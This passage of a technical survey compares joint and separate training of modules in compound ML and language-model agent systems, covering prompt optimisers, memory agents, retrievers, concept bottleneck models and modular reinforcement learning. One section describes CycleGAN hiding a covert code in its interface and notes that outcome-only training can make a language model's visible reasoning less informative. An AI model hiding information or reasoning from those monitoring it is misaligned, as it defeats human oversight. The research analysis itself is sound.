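
CANTANTE also uses a language model to assign blame, but it shows that model several attempts at the same task side by side. Zehle's reasoning is that judging whether an agent did well in absolute terms requires knowing what good work looks like for every task, whereas comparing attempts is easier. Each round has five steps:

1. For each agent, a separate optimiser proposes several candidate prompts, nine in the main experiments.
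2. The first candidates of all agents form one version of the system, the second candidates another, and so on. Four agents with nine candidates each have 6,561 possible combinations, but only nine of them run.
3. Each version attempts every task. The program records the score and what each agent wrote.
4. For each task, the program divides the versions at random into groups of three. A language model, the attributer, compares the runs in a group and gives every agent in every run a credit between −1 and 1.
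5. The program averages each prompt's credits over all tasks, and the agent's optimiser uses the averages to propose new prompts.

The attributer's instructions include an example in which the agents must find the number that gives 11 when doubled and increased by 3. In one run, the planner guesses 5 and the critic accepts it. The planner gets −1, the critic −0.8 and the formatter 1, because it presented the wrong answer correctly. In another run, the planner finds the right number, 4, but the formatter writes "x = 4" instead of the required "4". The formatter gets −1 and the planner gets 1. Both runs scored zero, so using the score alone would have given every agent the same credit.

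Zehle compared CANTANTE with MIPROv2 and with GEPA, which uses a language model's criticism of past runs to improve one agent's prompt at a time. Each method had a budget of 10 million tokens, although MIPROv2 needed more in two of its programming runs. The table gives the mean accuracy over three runs, in per cent, with the standard deviation.

| Method | Programming (MBPP) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) |
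|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 5.5 ± 1.6 | 59.2 ± 10.7 | 9.7 ± 3.0 |
| GEPA | 23.0 ± 18.3 | 61.3 ± 2.7 | 10.9 ± 3.9 |
| MIPROv2 | 18.4 ± 14.1 | 69.8 ± 7.1 | 14.2 ± 5.7 |
| CANTANTE | 41.9 ± 7.6 | 82.3 ± 4.4 | 11.9 ± 5.1 |

The gains in programming and mathematics are large. The starting prompts for programming were very weak, though, so some of the gain there may come from fixing basic faults. On HotpotQA, neither CANTANTE nor TextResNet clearly beat an optimiser that ignores which module is responsible.

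In a further test on GSM8K, Zehle isolated the effect of the credits by giving every agent the system's overall score instead of its own credit. With the same number of rounds, accuracy fell from 84.0% to 70.6%. Removing the attributer also saved tokens, and when Zehle used them for extra rounds, accuracy recovered to 79.6%. Separate credits therefore added about 4 points for the same token use, and much of CANTANTE's lead over MIPROv2 came from the optimiser it used for each agent.

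These figures come from a single run, as does the stranger finding that comparing runs in pairs instead of threes cut accuracy to 29.6%, half the average for the starting prompts. Zehle attributes the drop to overly noisy credits, since two runs offer too little variation to separate the agents' effects. Groups of five did about as well as groups of three.

The credits may also be biased. In the mathematics system, three agents did the same job, and a fourth combined their answers. The third agent's credits tracked the system's score most closely, and the first agent's hardly tracked it at all. Zehle suggests that the fourth agent gave more weight to whatever it read last, in which case the third agent did matter more. But the attributer is also a language model and could have the same bias. Swapping one agent's prompt and rerunning the system would help distinguish these explanations, but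 Zehle checked the credits only against the overall score.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access it needs | Bias | Variance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Derivatives of every module on the path | None | Low | Modules wait for each other |
| Synthetic gradients | Gradients or later predictions, to train the predictor | Depends on the predictor | Low | A predictor at each boundary |
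| Score function | The sender's probabilities and a score | None | High, especially for long messages | Many runs |
| Straight-through | Derivatives of the receiving module | Yes | Low | One backward pass |
| Counterfactual | Ability to rerun with one module changed | Misses or double-counts joint effects | Depends on how noisy the score is | Extra runs for each module |
| Shapley | Ability to rerun with any combination | None if complete | Depends on how noisy the score is | Doubles with each module |
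| TextResNet | Readable outputs and editable prompts | Depends on the projector | Not measured | Language-model calls for each module |
| CANTANTE | Readable outputs, editable prompts and a score | Depends on the attributer | Lower with larger groups | Several runs per task, plus the attributer |

Counterfactual and Shapley credit do not estimate a gradient, so "bias" for these methods refers to how well the credits divide the total gain. The two methods that use language models have no agreed true value to measure bias against.

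The choice of training method usually depends first on access to the models. If the developers of the Suez system own both models, they can use backpropagation for the language model and the score function for the retriever. If they can reach the language model only through another company's service, they can still train the retriever with the score function, though this requires many paid calls. If the retriever is also closed, they can only rewrite prompts or search queries, or swap in a different module and see whether the answers improve.

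## What does training modules together gain, and when does it fail?

Sending credit across a module boundary is worthwhile only if the system performs better than it would with each module trained separately. Papers often compare a jointly trained system with one of a different design, which mixes the effect of training with the effect of architecture. A fairer test keeps the architecture fixed and changes only which modules learn and what they learn from.

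### Three memory agents

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System*, ran such a test on CoMAM, a system that answers questions about conversations too long for a language model to read at once. Three agents work in sequence:

1. The extraction agent (3 billion parameters) reads the conversation and keeps whatever may matter later.
2. The profile agent (3 billion) condenses this into a description of the user's preferences and habits.
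3. The retrieval agent (7 billion) picks out relevant memories and chooses one of four answers.

Each agent has a local reward. For extraction and retrieval, it compares the items the agent selected with the evidence the question requires:

reward = α · |selected ∩ evidence| / |evidence| + (1 − α) · |selected ∩ evidence| / |selected ∪ evidence|

The reward for extraction and retrieval is a weighted average of two fractions. The first is the share of the evidence that the agent found. The second divides the number of evidence items found by the number of distinct items in the evidence and the agent's selection combined, so it also falls with every irrelevant item. The first fraction has weight α, which is 0.8 for extraction and 0.2 for retrieval, so irrelevant items lower the retrieval reward more. Suppose the evidence consists of four items and an agent selects six, including three of the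 four. The fractions are 3/4 and 3/7, so the reward is 0.69 for extraction and 0.49 for retrieval. For the profile agent, a frozen language model scores the description between 0 and 1. The global reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

CoMAM adds a share of the global reward to each local one. To set the shares, the program makes eight attempts at a question, ranks them by an agent's local reward and by the global reward, and measures how well the two rankings agree. Agents with better agreement get larger shares. The agreement score lies between 0 and 1, and with the formula Mao and colleagues use, no share can fall below 0.16 or exceed 0.58. (The pseudocode in their appendix applies the weight to the local reward instead, so it is unclear which version they ran.)

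The table gives the share of questions answered correctly, by length of conversation in tokens.

| Training | 32,000 | 128,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| One agent at a time, both rewards | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| All together, local rewards only | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| All together, global reward only | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| All together, both rewards, no weighting | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
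| All together, both rewards, weighted (CoMAM) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Mao and colleagues call the second row "independent" training, although each agent learned partly from the final answer while the other two stayed frozen. This is L3 on Borotschnig's scale, the same level as CoMAM. The 7 to 9 points between the second row and CoMAM therefore come from training the agents at the same time and from weighting the credit.

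Credit stays inside the modules only in the row with local rewards alone, at L2. That setup did at least as well as training one agent at a time, and CoMAM beat it by 5 to 7 points. This gap is the best estimate here of what cross-module credit added.

These differences are small, and the tests had only 100 questions for the shortest conversations and 200 for the others. On the shortest conversations, a 7-point difference is seven questions. At 65% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, and averaging several runs on the same questions does not remove it, so the order of the middle rows means little. CoMAM's lead over one-at-a-time training is more believable because it appears at all three lengths. Joint training also won by 3 to 5 points when a single shared model played all three roles.

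Joint training was also quicker. Adding up each agent's steps gives 170, 790 and 615 for separate training, and 68, 350 and 310 for joint training. (The paper prints 160 instead of 170 and 415 instead of 615, which does not match its own figures for each agent.) A step takes about as long either way, because frozen agents still have to run to produce an answer.

### How an answer trains a retriever

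Researchers have been training retrievers and generators together for longer. A typical neural retriever has two encoders, one that turns the question into a vector and one that does the same for each passage. It scores a passage by multiplying the two vectors together and converts the scores into probabilities. If q is the question, d a passage and a the right answer, then

p(a | q) = Σ p(d | q) · p(a | q, d)

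where the sum runs over the passages. The sum has derivatives, so the loss −log p(a | q) can train the retriever directly, without the noise of sampling one passage at a time.

In the Suez example, suppose the retriever gives a probability of 0.4 to the passage about the opening and 0.6 to the one about the digging. The language model gives "1869" a probability of 0.9 after reading the first and 0.1 after reading the second. The total probability of "1869" is 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42, and the first passage supplies 86% of it. Without needing a label for the right passage, gradient descent raises the first passage's score in proportion to the difference between 86% and 40%, and lowers the other's by the same amount. As with QAgent's reward, though, the retriever can be penalized when the language model misreads a passage.

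REALM and RAG, both from 2020, trained their retrievers this way. Their main obstacle was the index, which stores a vector for every passage so that searches are fast. Any change to the passage encoder makes all these vectors out of date. REALM recomputed the index at intervals during pre-training, then froze the passage encoder for fine-tuning. RAG kept the passage encoder frozen throughout and trained only the question encoder and the generator. Atlas (2023) trained both encoders but also tried freezing the passage encoder to reduce computation.

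In *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much keeping the encoder frozen hurts retrieval. On a collection of 68,000 passages, they unfroze it and rebuilt the index every 100 steps, which took less than two minutes each time. With RAG's training method, the right passage then ranked first for 48% of questions instead of 39%. On Wikipedia's 24 million passages, a rebuild took six hours, so rebuilding every 100 steps would have taken 1,200 hours, or 50 days, over a 20,000-step run. Rebuilding every 2,000 to 5,000 steps was feasible but brought only marginal gains.

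*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two further difficulties. Only the few highest-ranked passages contribute to the signal, and training is unstable unless the retriever is good at the start.

### Retriever and generator, apart or together

Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They paired two retrievers with two generators and trained all four combinations in several ways. In separate training, the retriever learned from labels marking relevant passages, and the generator learned from passages the original retriever had found. In joint training, both learned from the answer, using a version of RAG's loss.

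| What learns | Exact answers, HotpotQA | Exact answers, PopQA | Hours, HotpotQA | Hours, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% | 12.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Retriever | 11.1% | 18.2% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Generator | 28.4% | 32.1% | 23.8 | 2.9 |
| Both, separately | 29.3% | 40.6% | 27.4 | 3.2 |
| Both, jointly | 29.5% | 41.6% | 49.3 | 8.0 |

Joint training gained at most one point and took about twice as long or more. Retrievers found a relevant passage in their top five 2 to 3 points more often, but this barely changed the answers. Lawton and colleagues did not tune the learning rates for joint training, so they may have slightly understated its value.

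On PopQA, improving both modules also added more than the sum of their separate gains, without any joint training. The retriever alone added 5.6 points and the generator alone added 19.5, for a sum of 25.1, while the two together added 28. A better generator gets more out of better passages, even if neither module has learned from the other. Such a result shows that both modules were worth improving, but it isn't evidence for joint training.

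In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (Song, Long and Chang, 2026), joint training seems to do much more. The system, CoRAG, has a reranker, which reorders the retrieved documents and passes on the best few, and an 8-billion-parameter generator. Both learn from whether the response contains the right answer. After training, Song and colleagues swapped the original modules back in:

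| Reranker | Generator | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.8% | 63.2% | 75.0% | 49.7% |
| Original | Trained alone | 66.5% | 63.4% | 76.3% | 51.5% |
| Jointly trained | Original | 66.3% | 62.5% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Original | Jointly trained | 70.1% | 69.8% | 80.8% | 56.1% |
| Jointly trained | Jointly trained | 71.3% | 72.5% | 81.0% | 58.3% |

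The jointly trained system beat one with only a trained generator by 5 to 9 points. But Song and colleagues did not combine a separately trained reranker with a separately trained generator, the setup that did so well in Lawton's study.

Most of the gain also remained with the original reranker back in place. The second and fourth rows use the same modules in the same arrangement and differ only in whether the reranker was learning while the generator was. Training the two together added 4 to 6 points. Joint training may help partly because a changing reranker shows the generator a wider variety of documents. The reranker learned little that another generator could use. Song and colleagues suspect that once the generator could cope with poor rankings, there was less to gain from improving the reranker.

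### Search agents that train their own tools

Agents that search several times before answering usually treat the search engine as a fixed tool. In *CoSearch*, Zeng, Collins and colleagues (2026) first measured how much this limits performance. When they moved documents containing the correct answer to the top of each result list, a 7-billion-parameter agent's average score over seven question sets, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 0.546 to 0.626. They then added a ranker between the search engine and the agent. The agent scored 0.553 with a ranker that was trained on relevance data and then frozen, and 0.568 with one that was trained alongside the agent.

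Joint training closed about a fifth of the gap between the frozen ranker and perfect ranking. The paper's 6.6% gain over Search-R1 is larger because it includes improvements unrelated to training the ranker. The search engine stayed frozen, so nobody had to rebuild an index.

The training method, GRPO, compares several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that beat the average. This was hard to apply to the ranker because the agent phrases its searches differently in every attempt, so the ranker's inputs differ too. Zeng and colleagues therefore grouped searches that shared most of their words and compared rankings within each group. Testing several rankings of each search would have multiplied the number of attempts at every step. With eight attempts, three searches in each and four rankings per search, there would have been 8 · 4³ = 512 attempts. To limit the blame that could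 reach the ranker, they also trained it only on its own mistake when it placed an available useful document badly, and ignored the final answer.

*OASES* (2026) trains a search agent together with an evaluator that scores the agent's progress partway through a search. Results were worse when the evaluator did not learn alongside the agent, even when GPT-4o, a much larger frozen model, replaced it. The evaluator has to judge the kinds of searches the agent currently makes, and these change during training.

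Developers can also train modules in turn, rather than keep one frozen throughout or train both at once. In *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the agent learns with the retriever frozen, then the retriever learns from the improved agent's searches, and the cycle repeats. To find out which passages helped, the program gives the agent each of 20 candidates separately and lets it continue to a final answer. The method assigns counterfactual credit and avoids rebuilding the index in the middle of a training stage.

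### When stacked modules stop learning

All of these systems started from modules that already worked. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) showed that joint training can go badly when the modules don't already work. He built a 94-parameter module that must reproduce one of ten symbols after passing it through four units. One module learned this easily, but when he chained several and trained them end to end, each additional module made training take roughly ten times longer. With five modules, eight out of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations.

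He then placed the same modules on top of an ordinary network for classifying handwritten digits, where they only had to pass on the answer.

| Added modules | Result over 10 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 99.3% accuracy |
| 1 | Nearly 99%, after much longer training |
| 2 | 3 runs learned to recognise all ten digits |
| 3 | 1 run did |
| 4 | None learned anything |

With three or more modules, even the first-layer filters, which normally learn to detect edges, hardly moved from their random starting values. When the network started with well-trained filters and had four modules on top, it kept the filters but still failed to learn.

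Glasmachers' explanation is that every module's gradient depends on all the other modules, so no module gets a useful update direction while they all still fail. The gradient also shrinks as it passes back through each module. Each of the four sigmoid units has a slope of at most 0.25, and an output that spreads its probability evenly over ten symbols has a slope of 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09. Ignoring the weights, one module reduces the gradient to at most about 2% of its size, and four reduce it to less than a millionth.

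Deep networks now avoid much of this through residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The slope then becomes 1 plus the layer's own slope, so the gradient can flow back without passing through the weights. Residual connections, normalisation layers and the Adam optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, all existed by 2017, and very deep networks routinely train with them. But they do not fully answer Glasmachers. Residual connections would have made his task trivial, since a module that contributes nothing already copies its input. They also require input and output to have the same format, which is normal for layers but not for modules. A retriever, for example, takes a question and returns a list of passages, and the two cannot be added.

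His second experiment failed for a different reason. A robot on a small grid had to plan five moves in advance. One module learned to predict what each move would do, and the other used these predictions to choose the moves. Each module learned easily when the other was already correct. Trained together, they succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, the robot ended up turning on the spot, which avoided penalties. The predictor could learn only about places the robot visited, and the planner sent the robot only to places the predictor had already learned to value. Better gradients would not supply the missing experience. Training the predictor first, on random moves, solved the problem.

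### What intermediate labels save

Even when joint training works, it may need far more data. With self-driving cars in mind, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua showed in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) that, for some tasks, end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training each module on a meaningful intermediate result.

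For example, a system might look at five handwritten digits and report whether the number of odd ones is even. A separate module judges whether each digit is odd. Early in training, each module is right 60% of the time, which scores 0.2 on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1. If every digit has its own label, about 1/0.2² = 25 examples are enough to distinguish a module's judgement from chance.

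If only the final answer has a label, the modules' advantages multiply. The system's advantage is then 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, so it is right 50.016% of the time. Detecting that advantage takes about 1/0.00032², or 10 million, examples, and each additional digit multiplies the number of examples needed by 25. Until the advantage is detectable, the modules can learn almost nothing from the final score.

The argument assumes that someone knows which intermediate results matter and can pay to label them, which here means five labels per example instead of one. It also assumes that the modules' errors are independent and that a single error spoils the answer. If the system only had to count the odd digits, an improvement in one module would bring the count closer to the truth, and the number of examples needed would grow roughly in proportion to the number of digits. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua were also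 concerned with systems that must be extremely accurate, where rare errors matter most.

### Faster training, weaker generalisation

Training modules separately can have drawbacks even when good labels are available. Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernandez-Tejera (2019), in *Modularity as a Means for Complexity Management in Neural Networks Learning*, built a network that sorts lists of digits. A control module repeatedly chooses one of five operations, such as moving a pointer or swapping two digits. They trained the same network both module by module and as a whole.

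Training the modules separately was orders of magnitude faster, even when they trained one after another. But on lists longer than those used in training, the jointly trained network did better, and its accuracy declined more gradually.

Small errors add up over a long sort, which may explain the difference. Selection sort, the method the network learned, makes 21 comparisons for a list of seven digits and 91 for a list of fourteen. If a module trained alone is right 99% of the time, it gets all 21 comparisons right 81% of the time and all 91 right only 40% of the time. In joint training, the modules train on each other's imperfect outputs and the loss covers the whole sequence, so they can learn to keep errors from spreading.

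Castillo-Bolado and colleagues suggest another cause. They had trained the separate modules on noisy inputs and held them to a stricter standard of output, which may have hurt generalisation. Raising the learning rate for those modules improved generalisation slightly and more than halved the training time. The joint network learned from the final list and also from a loss on the control module's choices, and during training the correct choice replaced whatever the module had picked. The study therefore compares two ways of using intermediate labels and does not show how well joint training works without them.

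### When joint training pays

Joint training helps most when nobody can specify what a module should pass on. Lawton and colleagues had labels for the relevant passages, and separate training worked as well as joint training with less computation. It is harder to specify what a memory agent should remember, because that depends on what someone will later ask. Without any labels, a loss on the final answer may be the only way to train the module.

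The modules also need to work reasonably well before they are trained together. Pre-trained language models and retrievers do, which is probably why recent systems have not failed as Glasmachers' stacks did. Agents could still fail as his robot did, because they too learn only from what they try. Training each module separately before training them all together avoids both failures.

Before unfreezing a module, developers can measure the potential gain by replacing the module's output with an ideal one, as Zeng and colleagues did with search results. If perfect rankings would add only two points, a trained ranker cannot be expected to add more. A global reward works best alongside local ones. CoMAM's agents did better with both than with either alone, and in CoSearch, the final answer counted toward the ranker's reward only if the ranker had placed documents well.

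Finally, joint training suits modules that are likely to stay together. CoRAG's reranker raised scores by up to 2.7 points with CoRAG's own generator, but by at most half a point with the original generator.

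## How does end-to-end optimisation break the isolation of modules?

Joint training can produce modules that work well only with each other, as it did with CoRAG's reranker. We can see how this happens by following the earlier two-module example past its first step.

### Where joint training leaves the two modules

Module A correctly halves its input (a = 0.5), while module B triples its input instead of passing it on unchanged (b = 3). Suppose the training steps are so small that a and b change smoothly, which mathematicians call gradient flow. If e is the error at the output, a falls at the rate e · b · x and b falls at the rate e · a · x. It follows that a² and b² both fall at the rate 2 · e · a · b · x, so the difference between them never changes:

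a² − b² = 0.5² − 3² = −8.75

With x = 2, the output is 2ab, which reaches its target of 1 when ab = 0.5. Only one pair of positive numbers meets both conditions, a ≈ 0.169 and b ≈ 2.963. The loss there is zero, so training stops.

B is still almost as faulty as it was at the start, and more training would not help, because b² = a² + 8.75 means b can never fall below about 2.958. If we train B alone, with a stop-gradient to protect A, b goes to 1. The last two columns of the table show what happens if someone later replaces either module with a version that meets its specification.

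| What learns | a | b | z | Output | Output with a correct A | Output with a correct B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A and B, from the global loss | 0.169 | 2.963 | 0.34 | 1 | 2.96 | 0.34 |
| B only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both trained systems halve every input, so no test of the whole system could tell them apart. But joint training has changed z from half of x to about a sixth of x. This is interface drift, a change during training in what the values at an interface mean. The modules have also co-adapted, meaning that each now works only with its partner. Swapping in a correct B would have repaired the system before training, but breaks it after joint training.

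Adding A's local loss, ½(z − x/2)², to the global loss would prevent this, because only a = 0.5 and b = 1 make both losses zero. This works because the specified z contains everything B needs. If the specification omits information that would help lower the global loss, A can lower the total loss by deviating slightly from the specification.

### An interface that people can read

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies systems in which the interface between two modules is specified in ordinary words. The first module takes an image and predicts a list of concepts, such as whether a knee x-ray shows bone spurs. The second produces the final answer from those predictions alone. In one task, it graded arthritis from ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, and in the other, it distinguished 200 bird species using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

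They trained the same pair of modules in three ways, which differ only in how credit flows:

- **Independent.** The concept module learns from concept labels, and the second module learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- **Sequential.** The concept module learns in the same way, but the second module then learns from its predictions. This has the same effect as a stop-gradient between them.
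- **Joint.** Both modules learn together from the loss on the answer plus λ times the loss on the concepts.

Independent and sequential training are at L2 on Borotschnig's scale. Joint training is at L4, although the concept loss partly constrains the interface. Joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training when λ, the weight on the concept loss, is close to zero, and approaches sequential training when λ is very large.

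| Training | Arthritis grade, error | Species, share wrong | Arthritis concepts, error | Bird attributes, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| End to end, no concept loss | 0.441 | 17.5% | – | – |

The arthritis errors are root mean square errors on a grade from 0 to 3. Joint training looks harmless by these measures. It identified more birds correctly than the other two methods and predicted concepts about as accurately.

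The models differ in how well they perform when someone corrects their concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change that value and let the second module recompute the grade. Correcting two concepts lowered the arthritis error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, probably because its second module had learned from true concepts.

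A joint model with λ = 0.01 did slightly worse on the arthritis task after Koh and colleagues replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones. Performance also drops in the two-module example when we install a correct A after joint training. The receiving module has adapted to values that no longer have their specified meaning.

A stronger concept loss can still preserve much of the interface's function. In another test, researchers trained the models on images in which each species appeared against its own type of background, then tested them with the backgrounds shuffled. The end-to-end model misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint and independent models each misclassified 48.2%. Joint training had therefore not made the concept model rely more on the background.

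### Extra information behind a correct label

Concept accuracy can stay high while the interface changes because the concept module passes on a number, even for a concept that is either present or absent, such as a bone spur. Values of 0.91 and 0.97 both mean "present", so a simple accuracy score doesn't distinguish them, but the second module can still respond to them differently. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's value carries information beyond the concept itself.

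*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman et al., 2021) tests for leakage by training arthritis models with only one concept and comparing each with a predictor that receives the concept's true value. For one of the ten concepts, the predictor with the true value had an error of 0.80. Independent training gave 0.79 and sequential training 0.75, but joint training gave 0.44, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts.

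Across all ten concepts, the joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, while predictions from the true concept values had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. A model that passes on only the concept should not beat the concept's true value by so much. Sequential models also beat the true value in most cases, by up to 0.09, so a little information beyond the concept got through even without joint training.

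Some of the other problems Margeloiu and colleagues found were not caused by joint training. They used methods that highlight the parts of an image that affect a prediction, and for the concept "wing pattern" these highlighted the whole bird in both joint and independent models. The concept module had learned to give the right label without relying only on the wing.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) made the missing information easier to trace. They generated three independent random numbers for each example, and the system had to predict whether at least two were positive. The interface had two concepts, the signs of the first two numbers. If those signs agree, they determine the answer, but if they differ, the answer depends on the third number.

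The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so guessing scores 0.5. A model that uses only the true signs of two numbers can score at most 0.875, because a positive and a negative example tie a quarter of the time. The jointly trained model scored 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a value that encoded only its own concept would have scored 0.5.

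Giving the model a spare, unlabelled output for the missing concept did not solve this. The output did not reliably learn the third sign, and it sometimes carried information about the first two. Even with all three concepts labelled, each output revealed something about the others. Labelling every concept therefore makes leakage less likely but does not guarantee that each output carries information only about its own concept.

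### Leakage without joint training

A stop-gradient also doesn't guarantee that a module passes on only the information it is meant to. Mahinpei and colleagues removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits and trained a concept module to report whether a digit was a four and whether it was a five. The right answer to both was always no. They then froze this module and trained a second one to decide from its two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. The second module reached 69% accuracy, though true concept labels would allow only 50%.

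The concept module's confidence that a digit is not a four varies with the digit's shape, and the second module learned to use these variations even though the first was not trained to convey them. Joint training goes further by rewarding the first module for encoding extra information in its output. Gradient isolation removes that reward, but it does not prevent the second module from using information the output already contains.

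Independent training avoids both because the second module trains only on true concepts. The drawback, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), is that when the model is used, this module receives predicted concepts, which are noisier than the ones it trained on.

Joint training does not always gain from leakage. In a cooperative cooking game, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that agents with a jointly trained concept layer earned about the same reward as agents with a stop-gradient after it. This suggests that the jointly trained agents did not rely on hidden information in their concepts, at least in that simple environment.

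*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes two networks, one that turned aerial photographs into street maps and another that turned the maps back into photographs. They were trained together, partly on how closely the reconstructed photograph matched the original. A street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, yet the reconstructions contained details that nobody could see in the map. The first network had encoded these details in a faint, fine-grained pattern that the second had learned to decode, so the interface between them carried a hidden code as well as a map. For a similar reason, training a language model only on the outcome of its work can make its readable reasoning less informative about how it reached that outcome.

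### Measuring and limiting leakage

Leakage does not lower accuracy, so ordinary performance tests miss it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps it predict "male". The paper's leakage score compares how well learned and true concepts predict the answer, starting with the concepts least correlated with the answer. If learned concepts that should be irrelevant help predict the answer, they carry information beyond the concepts they are named for.

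Other measures use mutual information, written I, which is the amount that knowing one quantity tells us about another. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two kinds of leakage this way. If C is a concept's true value, Ĉ is what the model passes on in its place and Y is the final answer, there is task leakage when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Inter-concept leakage is the same comparison with another concept in place of Y. Researchers can only estimate these quantities, because Ĉ is usually continuous and may be a long list of numbers.

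*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Two designs that represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number scored 0.098 and 0.108, as one would expect from a wider interface. These figures come from a single run. A fourth design scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low score can therefore mean either that the interface is clean or that the system bypasses it.

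The simplest remedy is to restrict what one module passes to the next, for example by rounding every concept to 0 or 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this rounding as an ad hoc limit on information. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), it reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal much about a digit.

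Narrowing what one module passes to the next can also reduce accuracy. When Koh and colleagues passed on probabilities instead of raw scores in a joint model, the share of misidentified birds rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, though corrections worked better. They suspect that the probabilities made training harder, so reduced leakage may explain only part of the lost accuracy.

### Is some leakage worth keeping?

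Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a system that passes on nothing else cannot be accurate. He proposes allowing the extra information but keeping it apart from the labelled concepts, so that correcting a concept changes only the part that represents it.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error on the final answer when every concept has its true value. In the two-module example, this is B's error when z is correct, ½(b · x/2 − 1)². With x = 2, the term is zero only at b = 1, and the global loss then brings a to 0.5. A's local loss fixes the drift by holding the sender to the specification, while his term fixes it by training the receiver to work with correct input.

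He tested this on a version of the bird task with only 22 concepts. One model's interface had those 22 concepts plus 500 unlabelled numbers that could carry any information. With the extra term, this model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independent model limited to the concepts. It predicted the concepts almost as accurately as the independent model, and correcting them improved its answers. Without the term, models with this many unlabelled numbers hardly responded to corrections.

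The extra term also affected which concepts the model relied on. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs to which the second module gave the most weight. On average, 4.3 of them matched the independent model's five, close to the 4.5 that two independent models shared. Without the extra term, only 2.0 matched.

This is good evidence that a system can leak and still respond sensibly to corrections. Whether that is enough depends on the reason for separating the modules. A radiologist who wants to correct the model loses little. But a developer could not swap in another concept module that reports the same 22 concepts, because the second module also depends on 500 numbers with no specification. Borotschnig's worry about covert channels between modules would also remain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections much less effective when the data change after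 training.

### Separate networks, shared updates

In all these cases, the modules have separate parameters, and the dependence comes from the way they learn. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) formalises this observation as a condition. It gives the example of a burrito restaurant where one cook heats the tortillas, another adds the meat and a third does the wrapping. If bad meat makes customers ill, their reviews should change only what the second cook does.

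A learning system is called dynamically modular if knowing one part after an update tells us nothing more about the other updated parts, once we know all the parts before the update and have a record of what the system just did. This requires that the parts start out independent, with no shared parameters, and that the signals that update them are also independent. A developer can check the second requirement without training anything, by drawing a diagram of how the algorithm computes each update. If two updates depend on the same intermediate quantity, they don't meet the requirement. In the two-module example, the error at the output is such a quantity because it appears in both gradients.

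Chang and colleagues applied this test to agents that choose from a list of actions, treating the part that scores each action as a separate module. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly, all fail. The probabilities must add up to 1, so every update contains a total that depends on all the actions. Suppose three actions each have a probability of 1/3, and the agent tries the third and gets a reward of −1. The update lowers the third action's score by 2/3 and raises the other two scores by 1/3 each, although the agent has learned nothing about those two actions.

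Some temporal-difference methods pass. These estimate the future reward that each action will lead to, and the single-step versions compare this estimate with what the next step reveals:

error = reward + best estimate at the next step − current estimate

If the chosen action's estimate was 0.8 and the agent gets no reward and expects none afterwards, the error is −0.8, and only that estimate changes. Methods that look several steps ahead fail the test because they update several decisions using the same sum of later rewards.

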